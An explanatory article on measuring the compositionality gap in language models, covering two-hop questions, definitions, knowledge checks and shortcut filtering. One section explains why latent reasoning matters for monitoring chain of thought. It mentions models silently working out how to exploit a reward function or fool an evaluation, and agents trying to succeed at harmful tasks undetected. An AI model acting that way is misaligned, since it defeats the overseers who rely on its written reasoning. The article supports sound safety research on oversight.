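# Measuring the compositionality gap in language models that know each single fact

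## Two-hop questions and the original definition of the gap

The compositionality gap measures how often a language model fails to combine two facts that it can state separately. A good model usually answers correctly when a question calls for one fact, such as who recorded a song or whom a singer married. When a question calls for two such facts, the model may get it wrong even though it answers a separate question about each one correctly. Ofir Press and colleagues named the gap in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, and researchers have since looked for it in dozens of models. But they have not all calculated it the same way, and the differences are large enough to change what a result means.

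### The parts of a two-hop question

A common example of a two-hop question in this literature is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The answer, Yoko Ono, depends on two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. The question never mentions Lennon. A question that needs only one of these facts is called a one-hop question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used the Imagine query as their running example and built a dataset of 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Two triples form a two-hop query when the first ends with the entity that begins the second.

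The usual notation treats each relation as a function. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write the two facts as

r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3,

so that the two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)), which is e3. Here e1 is "Imagine", r1 is "performer", e2 is John Lennon, r2 is "spouse" and e3 is Yoko Ono. (English puts the relations in the opposite order: "spouse" comes first in the question and second in the reasoning.) The song is the head entity, Lennon the bridge entity and Ono the answer entity, in the terms of a follow-up study, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

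A function has one value for each input, but some facts about people have several correct answers. John Lennon married twice, so a model that answered "Cynthia Powell" would be naming a real spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A grader that accepted only "Yoko Ono" would record this as a failure to compose. The first of the two Yang papers uses the only value or, when there are several, the best-known one. The second excludes facts with more than one answer.

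A model can answer in two ways. It can write out a chain of thought (CoT) first, saying that John Lennon performed the song and then naming his spouse. Or it can give a latent answer, writing "Yoko Ono" with nothing before it. Language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token comes out of one pass through the model's layers, called a forward pass. Once the model has written "John Lennon", later passes can use it, and what remains is a one-hop question about Lennon. Without that written step, the model has to get from the song to the start of Ono's name in a single pass. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, define implicit reasoning this way, as composition within one forward pass with no intermediate step put into words.

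Researchers get latent answers by asking for them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, told models to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning. Models sometimes include the bridge entity anyway. For a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, the reply "1984, United States" gives the intermediate step as well as the right country, and the second Yang paper excludes such replies. The compositionality gap concerns latent answers unless a study defines it differently.

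### Two tests and four outcomes

Measuring the gap takes two tests of the same model. The first is the knowledge check: the model gets "Who performed Imagine?" and "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" as separate questions, and it counts as knowing both facts if it answers both correctly. The second test is the two-hop question itself. Each question then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a model takes 100 two-hop questions with these results (the numbers are invented):

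| | Two-hop answer correct | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| At least one fact not known | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Raw accuracy is 25 out of 100, or 25%. This is the number an ordinary benchmark would report, and it mixes up two things that a study of composition needs to keep apart. Write k for the share of questions with both facts known, c for the success rate on those questions, and u for the success rate on the rest. Then

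raw accuracy = k × c + (1 − k) × u = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.25.

If the model then learns more facts, so that k rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but combines them no better than before, its raw accuracy rises to about 36%. Anyone looking only at that number would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at two-hop reasoning.

Conditional two-hop accuracy avoids this by using only the first row, where the model answers 24 of 60 questions correctly, or 40%. The compositionality gap is the other 36 of 60, or 60%. Counting the same 36 failures against all 100 questions gives 36%. This second figure is the first multiplied by k (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so it depends on how much the model knows. A model that knew both facts for only 10 questions, and failed all 10, would have a gap of 100% as a share of known questions but 10% as a share of all questions, so the second figure would make it look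 better at composing than the first model.

The single success in the bottom row is somewhat suspect because the model answered the two-hop question correctly despite failing the knowledge check on at least one of the facts it supposedly needed. It may have guessed or learned a direct association between the song and Ono, or the check may have marked a correct answer wrong.

In real data this cell can be far from empty. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, put multi-hop questions and their component questions to two models and cross-tabulated the results. One model, UnifiedQA, answered from what it had stored in training. The other, RAG, also received passages of text containing the answers. When a model had both components right, it got the multi-hop question right 85% of the time (UnifiedQA)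 or 88% (RAG). Their question set included comparisons and superlatives as well as chains of the Imagine kind. On the chains alone, UnifiedQA's four cells, in percent of questions, come out as follows:

| | Multi-hop answer correct | Multi-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both components correct | 24 | 3 |
| At least one component wrong | 9 | 64 |

That gap of about 11% is small, but the team had fine-tuned both models on multi-hop questions from the same dataset, so it is weak evidence about models without such training. The 9 in the bottom row is more interesting. More than a quarter of UnifiedQA's correct two-hop answers came on questions where it had missed a component. When only the first component was wrong, it still answered 61% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 4% when only the second was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model misidentified the artist who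 recorded "Party Ain't Over" as Chris Brown (it was Usher) but still correctly placed the home of the song's artist in Atlanta. Jiang and colleagues attribute results like these to shortcuts. Apart from errors in marking the first hop, it is hard to see what else would let a model skip it so often.

### What later papers take the gap to be

According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on natural-language questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, each of which required recalling two facts. They found that the models consistently failed on compositions whose separate hops they could solve. Later papers credit Press and colleagues with the idea and broadly agree on which cases to count, which are the 36 questions in the upper right of the invented table, but they disagree, or are vague, about what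 to divide that count by.

Balesni and colleagues restate the gap as the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model can answer the underlying one-hop questions but fails to combine them. On the invented table, this could mean 36 out of 60 or 36 out of 100. For real-world questions, they drew 1,500 questions for each model and type of question, and reported two-hop results only where the model had answered both one-hop questions. Scoring the invented table the same way gives a gap of 36 out of 60, or 60%.

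Khandelwal and Pavlick's definition varies in much the same way. Their text defines the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model gets both hops right and the composition wrong, which a reader could easily take as a proportion of all examples. In the caption to their results chart, they specify that the proportion is out of the examples for which the model can solve all the hops. Their reported numbers use the caption's definition. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on between 20% and 100% of the examples whose hops it could solve, depending on the task. Someone who reimplemented the measure from the text alone could get much smaller gaps from identical answers.

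A third version changes more than the denominator. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes Press and colleagues' gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. The invented table does not contain enough information to calculate this drop. If each of the 40 questions in the bottom row has exactly one missing fact, the model answers 160 of the 200 one-hop questions correctly, so single-hop accuracy is 80% and the drop is 55 percentage points. If all 40 have both facts missing, single-hop accuracy is 60% and the drop is 35 points. Neither calculation involves checking, for each question, whether the model failed despite knowing both facts. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues use a measure closer to the 60% failure rate among questions whose facts the model knows, but they also require the model's answers to stay stable under rephrasing.

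Subtraction also appears in work on arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chains two school maths problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second, and defines a reasoning gap as

Δ = S_comp − S1 × S2,

where S1 and S2 are a model's accuracies on the two sets of separate problems and S_comp is its accuracy on the chained ones. The product is what one would expect if success on the first problem and success on the second were independent and chaining cost nothing. Return to the invented model and let it answer 80% of first-hop and 80% of second-hop questions, which is compatible with knowing both facts in 60 cases. Then Δ is 0.25 − 0.64, or −39 points. The product predicts 64 questions with both facts known where the table has 60, because this model's misses never fall on the same question.

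Some authors use the phrase for the phenomenon without giving a formula. Venuto and Venuto call it a failure that Press and colleagues named. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that store each fact correctly but often fail to combine them, and it gives no ratio. Omitting the formula does little harm when a model knows nearly all the facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies. For people whom the training text described only one fact at a time, a model answered 97% of one-hop questions and about 1% of two-hop questions. The choice of denominator hardly matters here because k is so close to 1, but k is rarely that high for questions about the real world.

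Not every pair of success and failure counts can be used to calculate a compositionality gap. Biran and colleagues compared failures with successes to study what happens inside a model when composition fails. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used 351 failures and 388 successes. The failures' share of this sample, about 47%, isn't a compositionality gap because the researchers capped both groups by type of bridge entity, at 50 failures and 100 successes per type, to keep the groups about the same size. They also required the model to know both facts for the failures but only the first fact for the successes.

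Defining the gap as a share of known questions best fits its name, because this measures composition and excludes questions for which the model lacked a needed fact. In their study of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues compute the complement of this share, which they call latent composability, after removing cases that the model could have guessed. So, unless a study states a different definition, the compositionality gap means one minus conditional two-hop accuracy.

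### Why the size of the gap matters

The measurement can help when correcting what a model has stored. If a model composes facts, changing one of them should change its answers to every two-hop question that depends on it. Yang and colleagues point out in their first study that if the model has stored the two-hop answers separately, editing the single fact leaves those answers out of date.

The other use is in overseeing AI systems. People or other models can read a system's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. How much this reveals depends on how much the system can work out without writing. Suppose a model cannot get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono unless it first writes "John Lennon". Then a long harmful plan, with many more steps, would probably also have to pass through the text, where a monitor has a chance of catching it. Balesni and colleagues give this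 as their reason for studying two-hop questions. On this view, a large gap is reassuring, and if a model can chain facts silently, a clean-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

Balesni and colleagues doubt that the argument applies widely. A trivia question makes the model retrieve one fact from its parameters and then another. Safety researchers worry about different reasoning, such as working out how to exploit a flaw in the reward function used in training, or how an evaluation works and what would fool it. Most of the relevant facts might then be in the prompt already, or the model might represent them far more prominently than it does the marriages of musicians. A model could therefore do badly on latent trivia and still reason silently about the task in front of it. Balesni and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which agents attempt harmful tasks in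 a controlled setting while another model monitors their written reasoning, to see whether the agents can succeed without being detected.

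## Checking that the model knows both facts

The knowledge check alone determines which row of the invented table a question falls into, and researchers have a good deal of freedom in how they run it. Balesni and colleagues ran a fairly typical version on real-world facts. For each one-hop question, they told the model that there is always an answer, and asked it to reply with a bare noun phrase and make its best guess if the answer was ambiguous. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in picking each token, to 0, so that the model always produced its most likely next token. They then had another model, GPT-4o, compare each reply with the dataset's answer, and told it to treat that answer as true even if it looked wrong. They counted the two-hop question only if GPT-4o marked both replies correct.

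The model then got the latent two-hop question with the same instruction, and the same grader scored its answer. This is sensible because an easier check would admit facts that the model cannot produce under the conditions of the real test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest ones could produce 10–20% of the facts only if they reasoned first. A check that allowed reasoning would count those facts as known. If a latent two-hop question then relied on one of them, the model's failure to recall it would probably look like a failure to compose.

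### Grading, sampling and wording

The strictest grader is exact match, which compares the reply with the expected text after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. It rejects "John Winston Lennon" unless the dataset lists that name as an alias. Yu and colleagues graded the same replies with exact match and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a pilot set of 411 facts from science and history. Mistral-7B passed on 114 facts under exact match and on 251 under Gemini. If someone paired these facts at random to make two-hop questions, Mistral-7B would pass on both facts for about 8% of the questions under exact match and 37% under Gemini.

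Model graders make mistakes too. One of Yu's team judged 225 replies without seeing Gemini's grades. This person agreed with 89% of Gemini's acceptances, but Gemini had rejected 43% of the replies that the person accepted. The sample deliberately included many disputed replies, so the usual rate is presumably lower. A wrong rejection in the knowledge check mostly just removes a usable question, but in the two-hop test it counts a success as a failure and makes the measured gap larger. Calderon and colleagues avoid some of these errors by adding two labels, one for replies that are right at a different level of detail and one for non-answers, and leaving both out of the score.

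At temperature 0 the researcher sees one reply, which need not be the reply that the model rates as most likely overall. Say a model gives "Paul" a 40% chance of being the first word, spread over several surnames, and "John" a 35% chance, nearly always followed by "Lennon". It will start with "Paul" even though "John Lennon" is its likeliest full reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this as one reason not to judge knowledge from a single reply. Calderon and colleagues instead drew eight replies per question at temperature 1. They counted the question as answered if

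c / (c + i) > 0.5,

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect replies.

Asking in several wordings also makes a lucky pass less likely. A model with an independent 50% chance of answering each wording correctly would pass four wordings only 6% of the time. But the rewordings must not add clues to the answer. The paraphrasing instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require the same truth conditions, no new sub-questions and the same written form of the answer. "Which former Beatle performed Imagine?" would break these rules because it narrows the possible answers to a few people.

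Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones and found no significant difference in overall scores in 104 tests. But overall scores can stay the same even if one fact passes only in the first wording and another only in the second. The direction of the question did make a difference. Of the facts that GPT-5 had stored, by their test, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. A knowledge check should therefore ask for each fact in the direction that the chain uses. If the chain goes from "Imagine" to Lennon, the check should test that step rather than whether the model can list Lennon's songs.

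The second question also needs a name. Biran and colleagues always used the true bridge entity, as in "The spouse of John Lennon is". The alternative is to use the name the model gave in answer to the first question. If the check requires both answers to be right, the two methods keep the same questions, apart from differences in how the name is written, because any model that passes the first half has named Lennon. The methods differ only when the first answer is wrong. Suppose a model names Paul McCartney as the performer of "Imagine" and answers the two-hop question with "Nancy Shevell", McCartney's wife. It has correctly combined two of its own answers, although the first is false. The usual check drops this question, which limits the sample to questions whose single facts the model knows but discards some evidence of composition.

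### What a lax check does

Suppose a model gets 60% of two-hop questions right when it really knows both facts, and 2% right when it doesn't. With a perfect check, conditional two-hop accuracy is 60% and the gap is 40%. Now suppose that for 20% of the admitted questions the model guessed one of the facts, or the grader was too generous. Measured accuracy becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484,

or 48.4%, and the gap grows to 51.6% although the model composes exactly as well as before. In general, if w is the share of admitted questions that the model doesn't really know, measured accuracy falls short of the truth by w × (c − u), where c and u are the success rates on known and unknown questions.

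The value of w will often differ between models, which is a bigger problem for studying scale. If a small model and a large one both compose at 60%, but w is 30% for the small model and 5% for the large one, their measured accuracies are 42.6% and 57.1%. The large model seems more than 14 points better at composing, but the whole difference comes from its better knowledge.

The success rate on unknown questions isn't always low, either. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, UnifiedQA answered 61% of two-hop questions correctly when it had missed only the first component. With 61% in place of 2%, the measured accuracy in the first example would be 60.2%. The lax check would barely change the result, and the shortcuts behind a fifth of the sample would go unnoticed.

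### What a strict check leaves out

Requiring more correct answers per fact filters out lucky guesses, but it also filters out facts the model knows. If a model answers each wording of a fact correctly 95% of the time, independently, it answers all four wordings of one fact correctly 81% of the time, and all four wordings of both facts 66% of the time. The check therefore excludes about a third of the questions, even though most people would say that the model knows the facts behind them.

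The questions that remain after this check favor popular facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all of both (99.5% and 94.5%), but without reasoning it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones, so about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the obscure ones pass. If both facts in a question come from the same group and pass independently, 71% of the popular questions and 36% of the obscure ones remain. A pool that started half popular ends up about two-thirds popular.

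Popular facts may well be easier to compose, for reasons that have little to do with reasoning skill. A page about John Lennon is likely to mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues found that a model could combine newly taught facts when the two had appeared in the same training document, whereas the model studied by Karmim and colleagues almost never combined facts that its training text had given one at a time. Real facts that appear only in isolation are probably obscure, and a strict check tends to remove obscure facts. A strict check therefore probably understates the gap, while a lax one usually overstates it. Reporting conditional accuracy separately for popular and obscure facts would show the size of the bias, though each sample would be smaller.

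### A double check: *Composition Collapse*

Yu and colleagues worried that ordinary checks are too lax, so their 2026 study, *Composition Collapse*, requires each question to pass two checks. The questions draw on 79 dated historical events, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876, each worded four ways. First, the model must answer correctly in every wording of every fact involved. Then it must correctly answer each sub-question of the main question on its own. Yu and colleagues use the term "residual composition failure" for the share of questions that pass both checks and still get a wrong final answer.

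The benchmark has 390 main questions and 2,490 sub-questions. A question's depth, which ranges from 2 to 11, is roughly the number of facts it needs. At depth 2, the model has to say which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Deeper questions ask it to sort events by date, or to pick out those that fall after a given event or between two others. These questions are not chains like the "Imagine" example, because they have no bridge entity and the model can look up the dates in any order. The prompt also asks for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the answers are not latent. The failure rates are therefore not comparable with compositionality gaps from other studies, though the effect of the double check on the sample is more likely to carry over.

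The stability check removes 15–44% of the questions that pass the ordinary sub-question check (an appendix gives 14–48%). Without it, aggregate failure is 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model, which is the direction the calculation above predicts. The bias may be fairly small only because these models fail most of the deeper questions anyway, and w × (c − u) can't be large when c is low. A lax check would distort the score more for a model that composes well.

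The study's main result compares three models with nearly equal stability, the share of fact questions a model answers correctly across wordings. Stability was 87.7% for Qwen3-8B, 88.0% for DeepHermes-3 and 89.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the depth-2 questions that passed both checks, Qwen3 failed 0%, DeepHermes 47% and Qwen2.5 12%. Yu and colleagues link these differences to the models' training after pretraining. Qwen3 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, DeepHermes learned to imitate written reasoning, and Qwen2.5 learned from human preferences. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

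It also rests on 17, 19 and 25 questions. No failures in 17 tries is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%, and DeepHermes did about as well as a coin toss would on questions with two possible answers. The appendices contain larger sets of short questions, which give a different picture:

| Model | Depth 2, main benchmark | Questions on 113 shared facts | Science and history pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
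| Qwen3-8B | 0% of 17 | 0% of 360 | 21% of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% of 25 | 11% of 360 | 27% of 98 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 47% of 19 | 16% of 360 | 24% of 88 |

Qwen3 leads in every column, and it did far better on a set of harder short questions, with 3% failures against 40–50% for the other two. But the 47-point spread shrinks to 16 points on the shared facts and 6 points on the pilot, where DeepHermes comes out slightly ahead of Qwen2.5. The 113 shared facts were ones that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B all knew. DeepHermes wasn't used in the selection, so a few of its failures there may be gaps in knowledge. This evidence makes it plausible that training can change composition while knowledge stays level, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

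Yu and colleagues report testing six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, although their tables list more. Some are base models, which haven't had the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Very little of the base models' output passed the stability check. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 0%, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models lack stable knowledge of the facts. It seems at least as likely that the models couldn't follow the prompt, which asks for reasoning and an answer inside separate tags. After the team trained the base Mistral-7B on about 200 of these composition questions, with rewards for correct answers and correct format, 34 questions at depth 4 passed both checks. So little training probably didn't teach the model the dates these questions rely on.

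Even after a double check, the result depends on how the researcher asks the main question. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 questions whose facts it stably knew, in three formats. It got 26.2% right with the standard prompt, 19.7% when they dropped the request for reasoning, and 15.6% in plain text. Much of the drop came from refusals. The prompt allows the reply "insufficient evidence", which the model gave 3.3%, 25.4% and 45.9% of the time, respectively. Balesni and colleagues instructed models to guess because there is always an answer. That instruction would presumably have turned some of these refusals into right answers.

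For these reasons, the limitations section describes residual failure as an upper bound on real composition failure. The team re-examined 251 failures from the shared-fact and pilot sets and attributed 70 (28%) to scoring or format, but the limitations section gives a figure of 14–21%. That section also restricts the findings to facts about dates.

### Starting from facts that models already know

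Researchers can also skip the check for each model and write questions only from facts that strong models almost always get right, as in the dataset behind *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Every model gets the same questions, and grading errors in the check can't distort the sample. If a model knows 98% of the facts, it knows both facts for about 96% of the questions, assuming independence. If it combines the facts correctly on 60% of those questions, its raw accuracy is about 58%, which is close enough to 60% for most purposes.

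This fails for weaker models. A model that knows 80% of the same facts knows both facts for only 64% of the questions, so its raw accuracy is 39% even if it composes them just as well. Comparisons that use a dataset like this still need to check which facts the weaker models know. The dataset also favors famous facts, as the strict check does.

### Knowing a fact and having it available

A model can store a fact and still fail the check. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that show it the original Wikipedia passage. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers four questions, two wordings in each direction. In their February 2026 study, the then-frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning.

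Gekhman and colleagues do away with the single reply. They collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question, have the model score each one, and define its knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

K is the share of wrong answers that score lower than the right one. If "Yoko Ono" outscores three of four wrong candidates for Lennon's spouse, K is 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that takes its internal states as input. In tests of three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, with the classifier's scores than with the output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced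 the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

This matters especially for the bridge entity. The model never has to write "John Lennon" to answer latently, so a check that requires the name is stricter than the two-hop question. Some of the two-hop successes in the bottom row of the table may come from facts that the model could use but not state.

The reverse case, in which a model can state a fact but cannot use it halfway through a question, matters more for the gap. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could state. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into a ranking of likely next words. At the end of a direct prompt ending in "was written by", the author was among the top ten words for 78% of the works. At the corresponding point in "The person who wrote [the work] died in",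 the author was in the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at every layer from 8 to 26. When the researchers replaced the state there with the one the model produces when it reads the author's name, two-hop accuracy rose from 27% to 39%.

The logit lens can miss a name that the model represents in some other form. Biran and colleagues had the model put its own intermediate states into words. Depending on the model, this recovered the bridge entity in 41–78% of the questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They think the model often identifies Lennon as the performer too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In up to 66% of the failures, they could get the right answer by copying a later state back into an earlier layer, which gives the model more layers to finish in. That figure counts a success if any of many layer combinations worked, so it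 mainly shows that the model could often have retrieved the second fact.

Zhang and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small transformer trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model learned every single fact and was also trained on two-hop questions that used some of them. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. Their explanation is that for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup themselves, which they have never done for that fact.

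The usual check asks the model for each fact directly. A model can pass by answering "Yoko Ono" when asked about Lennon's spouse, yet fail to use that fact in a two-step question. One could conclude that it doesn't fully know the second fact, because it can only produce it when asked directly, and that a proper check would exclude the question. But the clearest proof that a model can use a fact in a chain is that it answers a chained question correctly. A check that required this would exclude nearly every failure and shrink the gap to almost nothing by definition. Asking directly avoids this circularity. Its defenders can add that the compositionality gap was meant to detect exactly these cases, where a model has a fact but can't use it in the next step.

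Knowing whether a repair works one fact at a time or for all facts at once would help decide between these views. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, it worked one fact at a time. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed accuracy on the relation's other facts, which went from 54% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, removed the failure in all their test groups by running the model's state through the same layers twice, which suggests a general limit in how the model computes. Yu and colleagues also report a general improvement. Reinforcement learning on questions of depths 2 and 4 cut Qwen2.5's failures at depth 4 from 70% to 25%, with hardly any change in stability. But they trained on 120 questions, the same number as the benchmark contains at those two depths, so the model may have been trained on the test questions. At depth 6, which the training left out, failures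 fell only from 79% to 60%, and the model could write some reasoning in both cases.

The cause of the gap makes little immediate difference to monitoring a model's written reasoning, because either way the model can't combine the facts without writing out the steps. The cause matters more for predicting what larger models will do. If models have to learn each fact in a usable form, the gap should close first for facts that appear in many contexts in the training data. A model could then combine famous facts easily while still failing to combine obscure ones that it can recite.

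## Excluding answers reached by shortcuts or guessing

A model can pass the knowledge check on both facts and answer the two-hop question correctly without combining them. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games, in Los Angeles. But Johansson is an American actress, so text about her often mentions the United States, and the model may have learned to connect the two names regardless of the question. Or it may ignore her and guess the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other.

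In their study of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues call the link from Johansson to the United States a subject-object shortcut, and the guess from the wording of the question a relation-object shortcut. Both give the same answer as composition, so the answer alone can't show how the model reached it. To avoid subject-object shortcuts, researchers mainly choose questions whose head and answer entities are only weakly related. To detect relation-object shortcuts, they remove part of the question and check whether the model still answers correctly.

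### How SOCRATES keeps the head and answer entities apart

Yang and colleagues built the dataset SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning") from Wikidata. They looked for pairs of facts that are each fairly well known but that people rarely have reason to combine, such as a musician's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They preferred relations with many possible bridge entities and avoided types of answer with few possible values, such as blood types. They also left out relations that change over time, including marriage, which rules out the "Imagine" question.

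For questions about where an event took place, the host country had to differ from the person's country of birth or citizenship. Another rule excluded cases where the name gives away the bridge entity. For example, a model can guess that the University of Washington is in the United States without knowing anything about the university. The team asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name of a university or person, and dropped the case if either guessed correctly. The remaining cases include the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, and Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

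This left about 100,000 cases. The team then looked for cases whose head and answer entities appear together in text that a model might have been trained on. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the team searched six public training corpora containing about 4.8 billion distinct documents. They removed a case if any name for the head entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer entity, which left about 32,000. Most of these had a year as the bridge entity, so the team discarded many of the year questions and ended up with 7,232 cases. Of these, 6,975 still have a year as the bridge entity, while only 166 have a country, 58 a university and 33 a city. Models do far better with countries than with years, so an average over SOCRATES mostly reflects how they do with years.

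The public corpora may lack some documents that a model was trained on. To check whether this affected the results, Yang and colleagues took the questions whose bridge entity was a country and also removed those whose head and answer entities appeared together in Google Search results, which cover roughly 400 billion documents. Only five models still had 30 or more usable questions. Their conditional accuracy fell by an average of 3% of its earlier value, which suggests that missed documents didn't cause the high scores on country questions.

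The team needed no stand-in for one small model, OLMo 7B, because its developers have published its training data in the order it was used. The team found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, had never seen the head and answer entities in the same training sequence, and showed no sign of guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The numbers are tiny, but direct memorization is an implausible explanation for these answers.

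Yang and colleagues also searched for direct links between the celebrity and the answer in Compositional Celebrities, the dataset Press and colleagues used to introduce the compositionality gap. For 7,415 of its 8,693 questions (85.3%), the two appeared together in at least one document of a single corpus, Dolma v1.5, and the team counts all of these questions as open to a shortcut. The share was 21% for questions about the Urdu name of a celebrity's country and 100% for questions about its capital, where a direct link is easy to imagine. It was also 100% for questions about the country's rounded latitude, but a number such as 38 appears in so many documents that finding one that also names the celebrity is very weak evidence that a model connects the two. The search therefore could not rule out a direct link for 85.3% of the questions, but the share of correct answers that depended on one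 could be much lower.

To find out how much the precautions matter, the team made a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no filters, and scored it with the knowledge check alone. Averaged across models, conditional two-hop accuracy on SOCRATES with the full set of rules was about a third of that on the unfiltered dataset, and every model scored lower on SOCRATES.

### Asking only part of the question

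An ablated prompt is a two-hop question with a piece missing. If the model still gives the right answer, it evidently didn't need that piece. Biran and colleagues tried two ablated prompts for each query in their dataset. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a model that continues with "Yoko Ono" is just naming a famous spouse. "The spouse of Imagine is" keeps the song but leaves out the relation "performer", to catch a direct link between the song and Ono. They excluded a query for a model if it answered either prompt correctly. This removed 10–14% of the 82,020 queries, the most for Llama 3 70B and the fewest for Pythia 12B, so each model was tested on a slightly different set.

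A right answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" doesn't always come from a shortcut. Because a song can't have a spouse, the model might use the person most closely tied to the song, Lennon, and go from him to Ono. It would then have combined two facts and supplied the missing relation itself, but the rule would still exclude the query.

Yang and colleagues adopted this method for SOCRATES, but both of their ablated prompts leave out the head entity. One asks about the birth year of an unnamed person. The other is simply "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". Neither could reveal that a model links Johansson to the United States, so SOCRATES relies on its choice of facts and its document search for that. (The team writes that Biran and colleagues overlooked subject-object shortcuts, which seems a little unfair given "The spouse of Imagine is".)

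Two of the cases that Yang and colleagues marked as guessable show what these prompts can catch. In one, a model was asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born (1921). It correctly named Albert Einstein, but Einstein is also the obvious guess for a physics laureate when the year is missing. In the other, a model was asked who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born (1975). It correctly named Jack Nicklaus, but then added that the year was 1966, when Nicklaus also won. A model's later text needn't reflect how it reached its answer, but it's hard to believe that this model used 1975 to reach this one.

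### Two rules for leaving out guessable questions

Sometimes a model answers the partial question correctly but the full one incorrectly. For example, it might correctly answer "United States" when the prompt mentions no person, but answer "Greece" when the prompt mentions Johansson. Yang and colleagues count such a case as a failure. They drop a case that the model can solve from a partial question only if the model also answers the full question correctly. Balesni and colleagues drop every case that the model solves from a partial question, regardless of its answer to the full one.

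Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 30 of the two-hop questions correctly. It can solve 15 of the 100 from a partial question, and 10 of those 15 are among its successes (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Two-hop answer correct | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from a partial question | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Not solved from a partial question | 20 | 65 | 85 |
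| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

With no exclusions, conditional accuracy is 30%. Yang and colleagues' rule removes the 10 guessable successes, which leaves 20 out of 90, or 22.2%. Balesni and colleagues' rule removes the whole top row, including the 5 guessable failures, which leaves 20 out of 85, or 23.5%. Yang and colleagues' rule gives the lower figure because it keeps those 5 failures in the denominator while removing the guessable successes.

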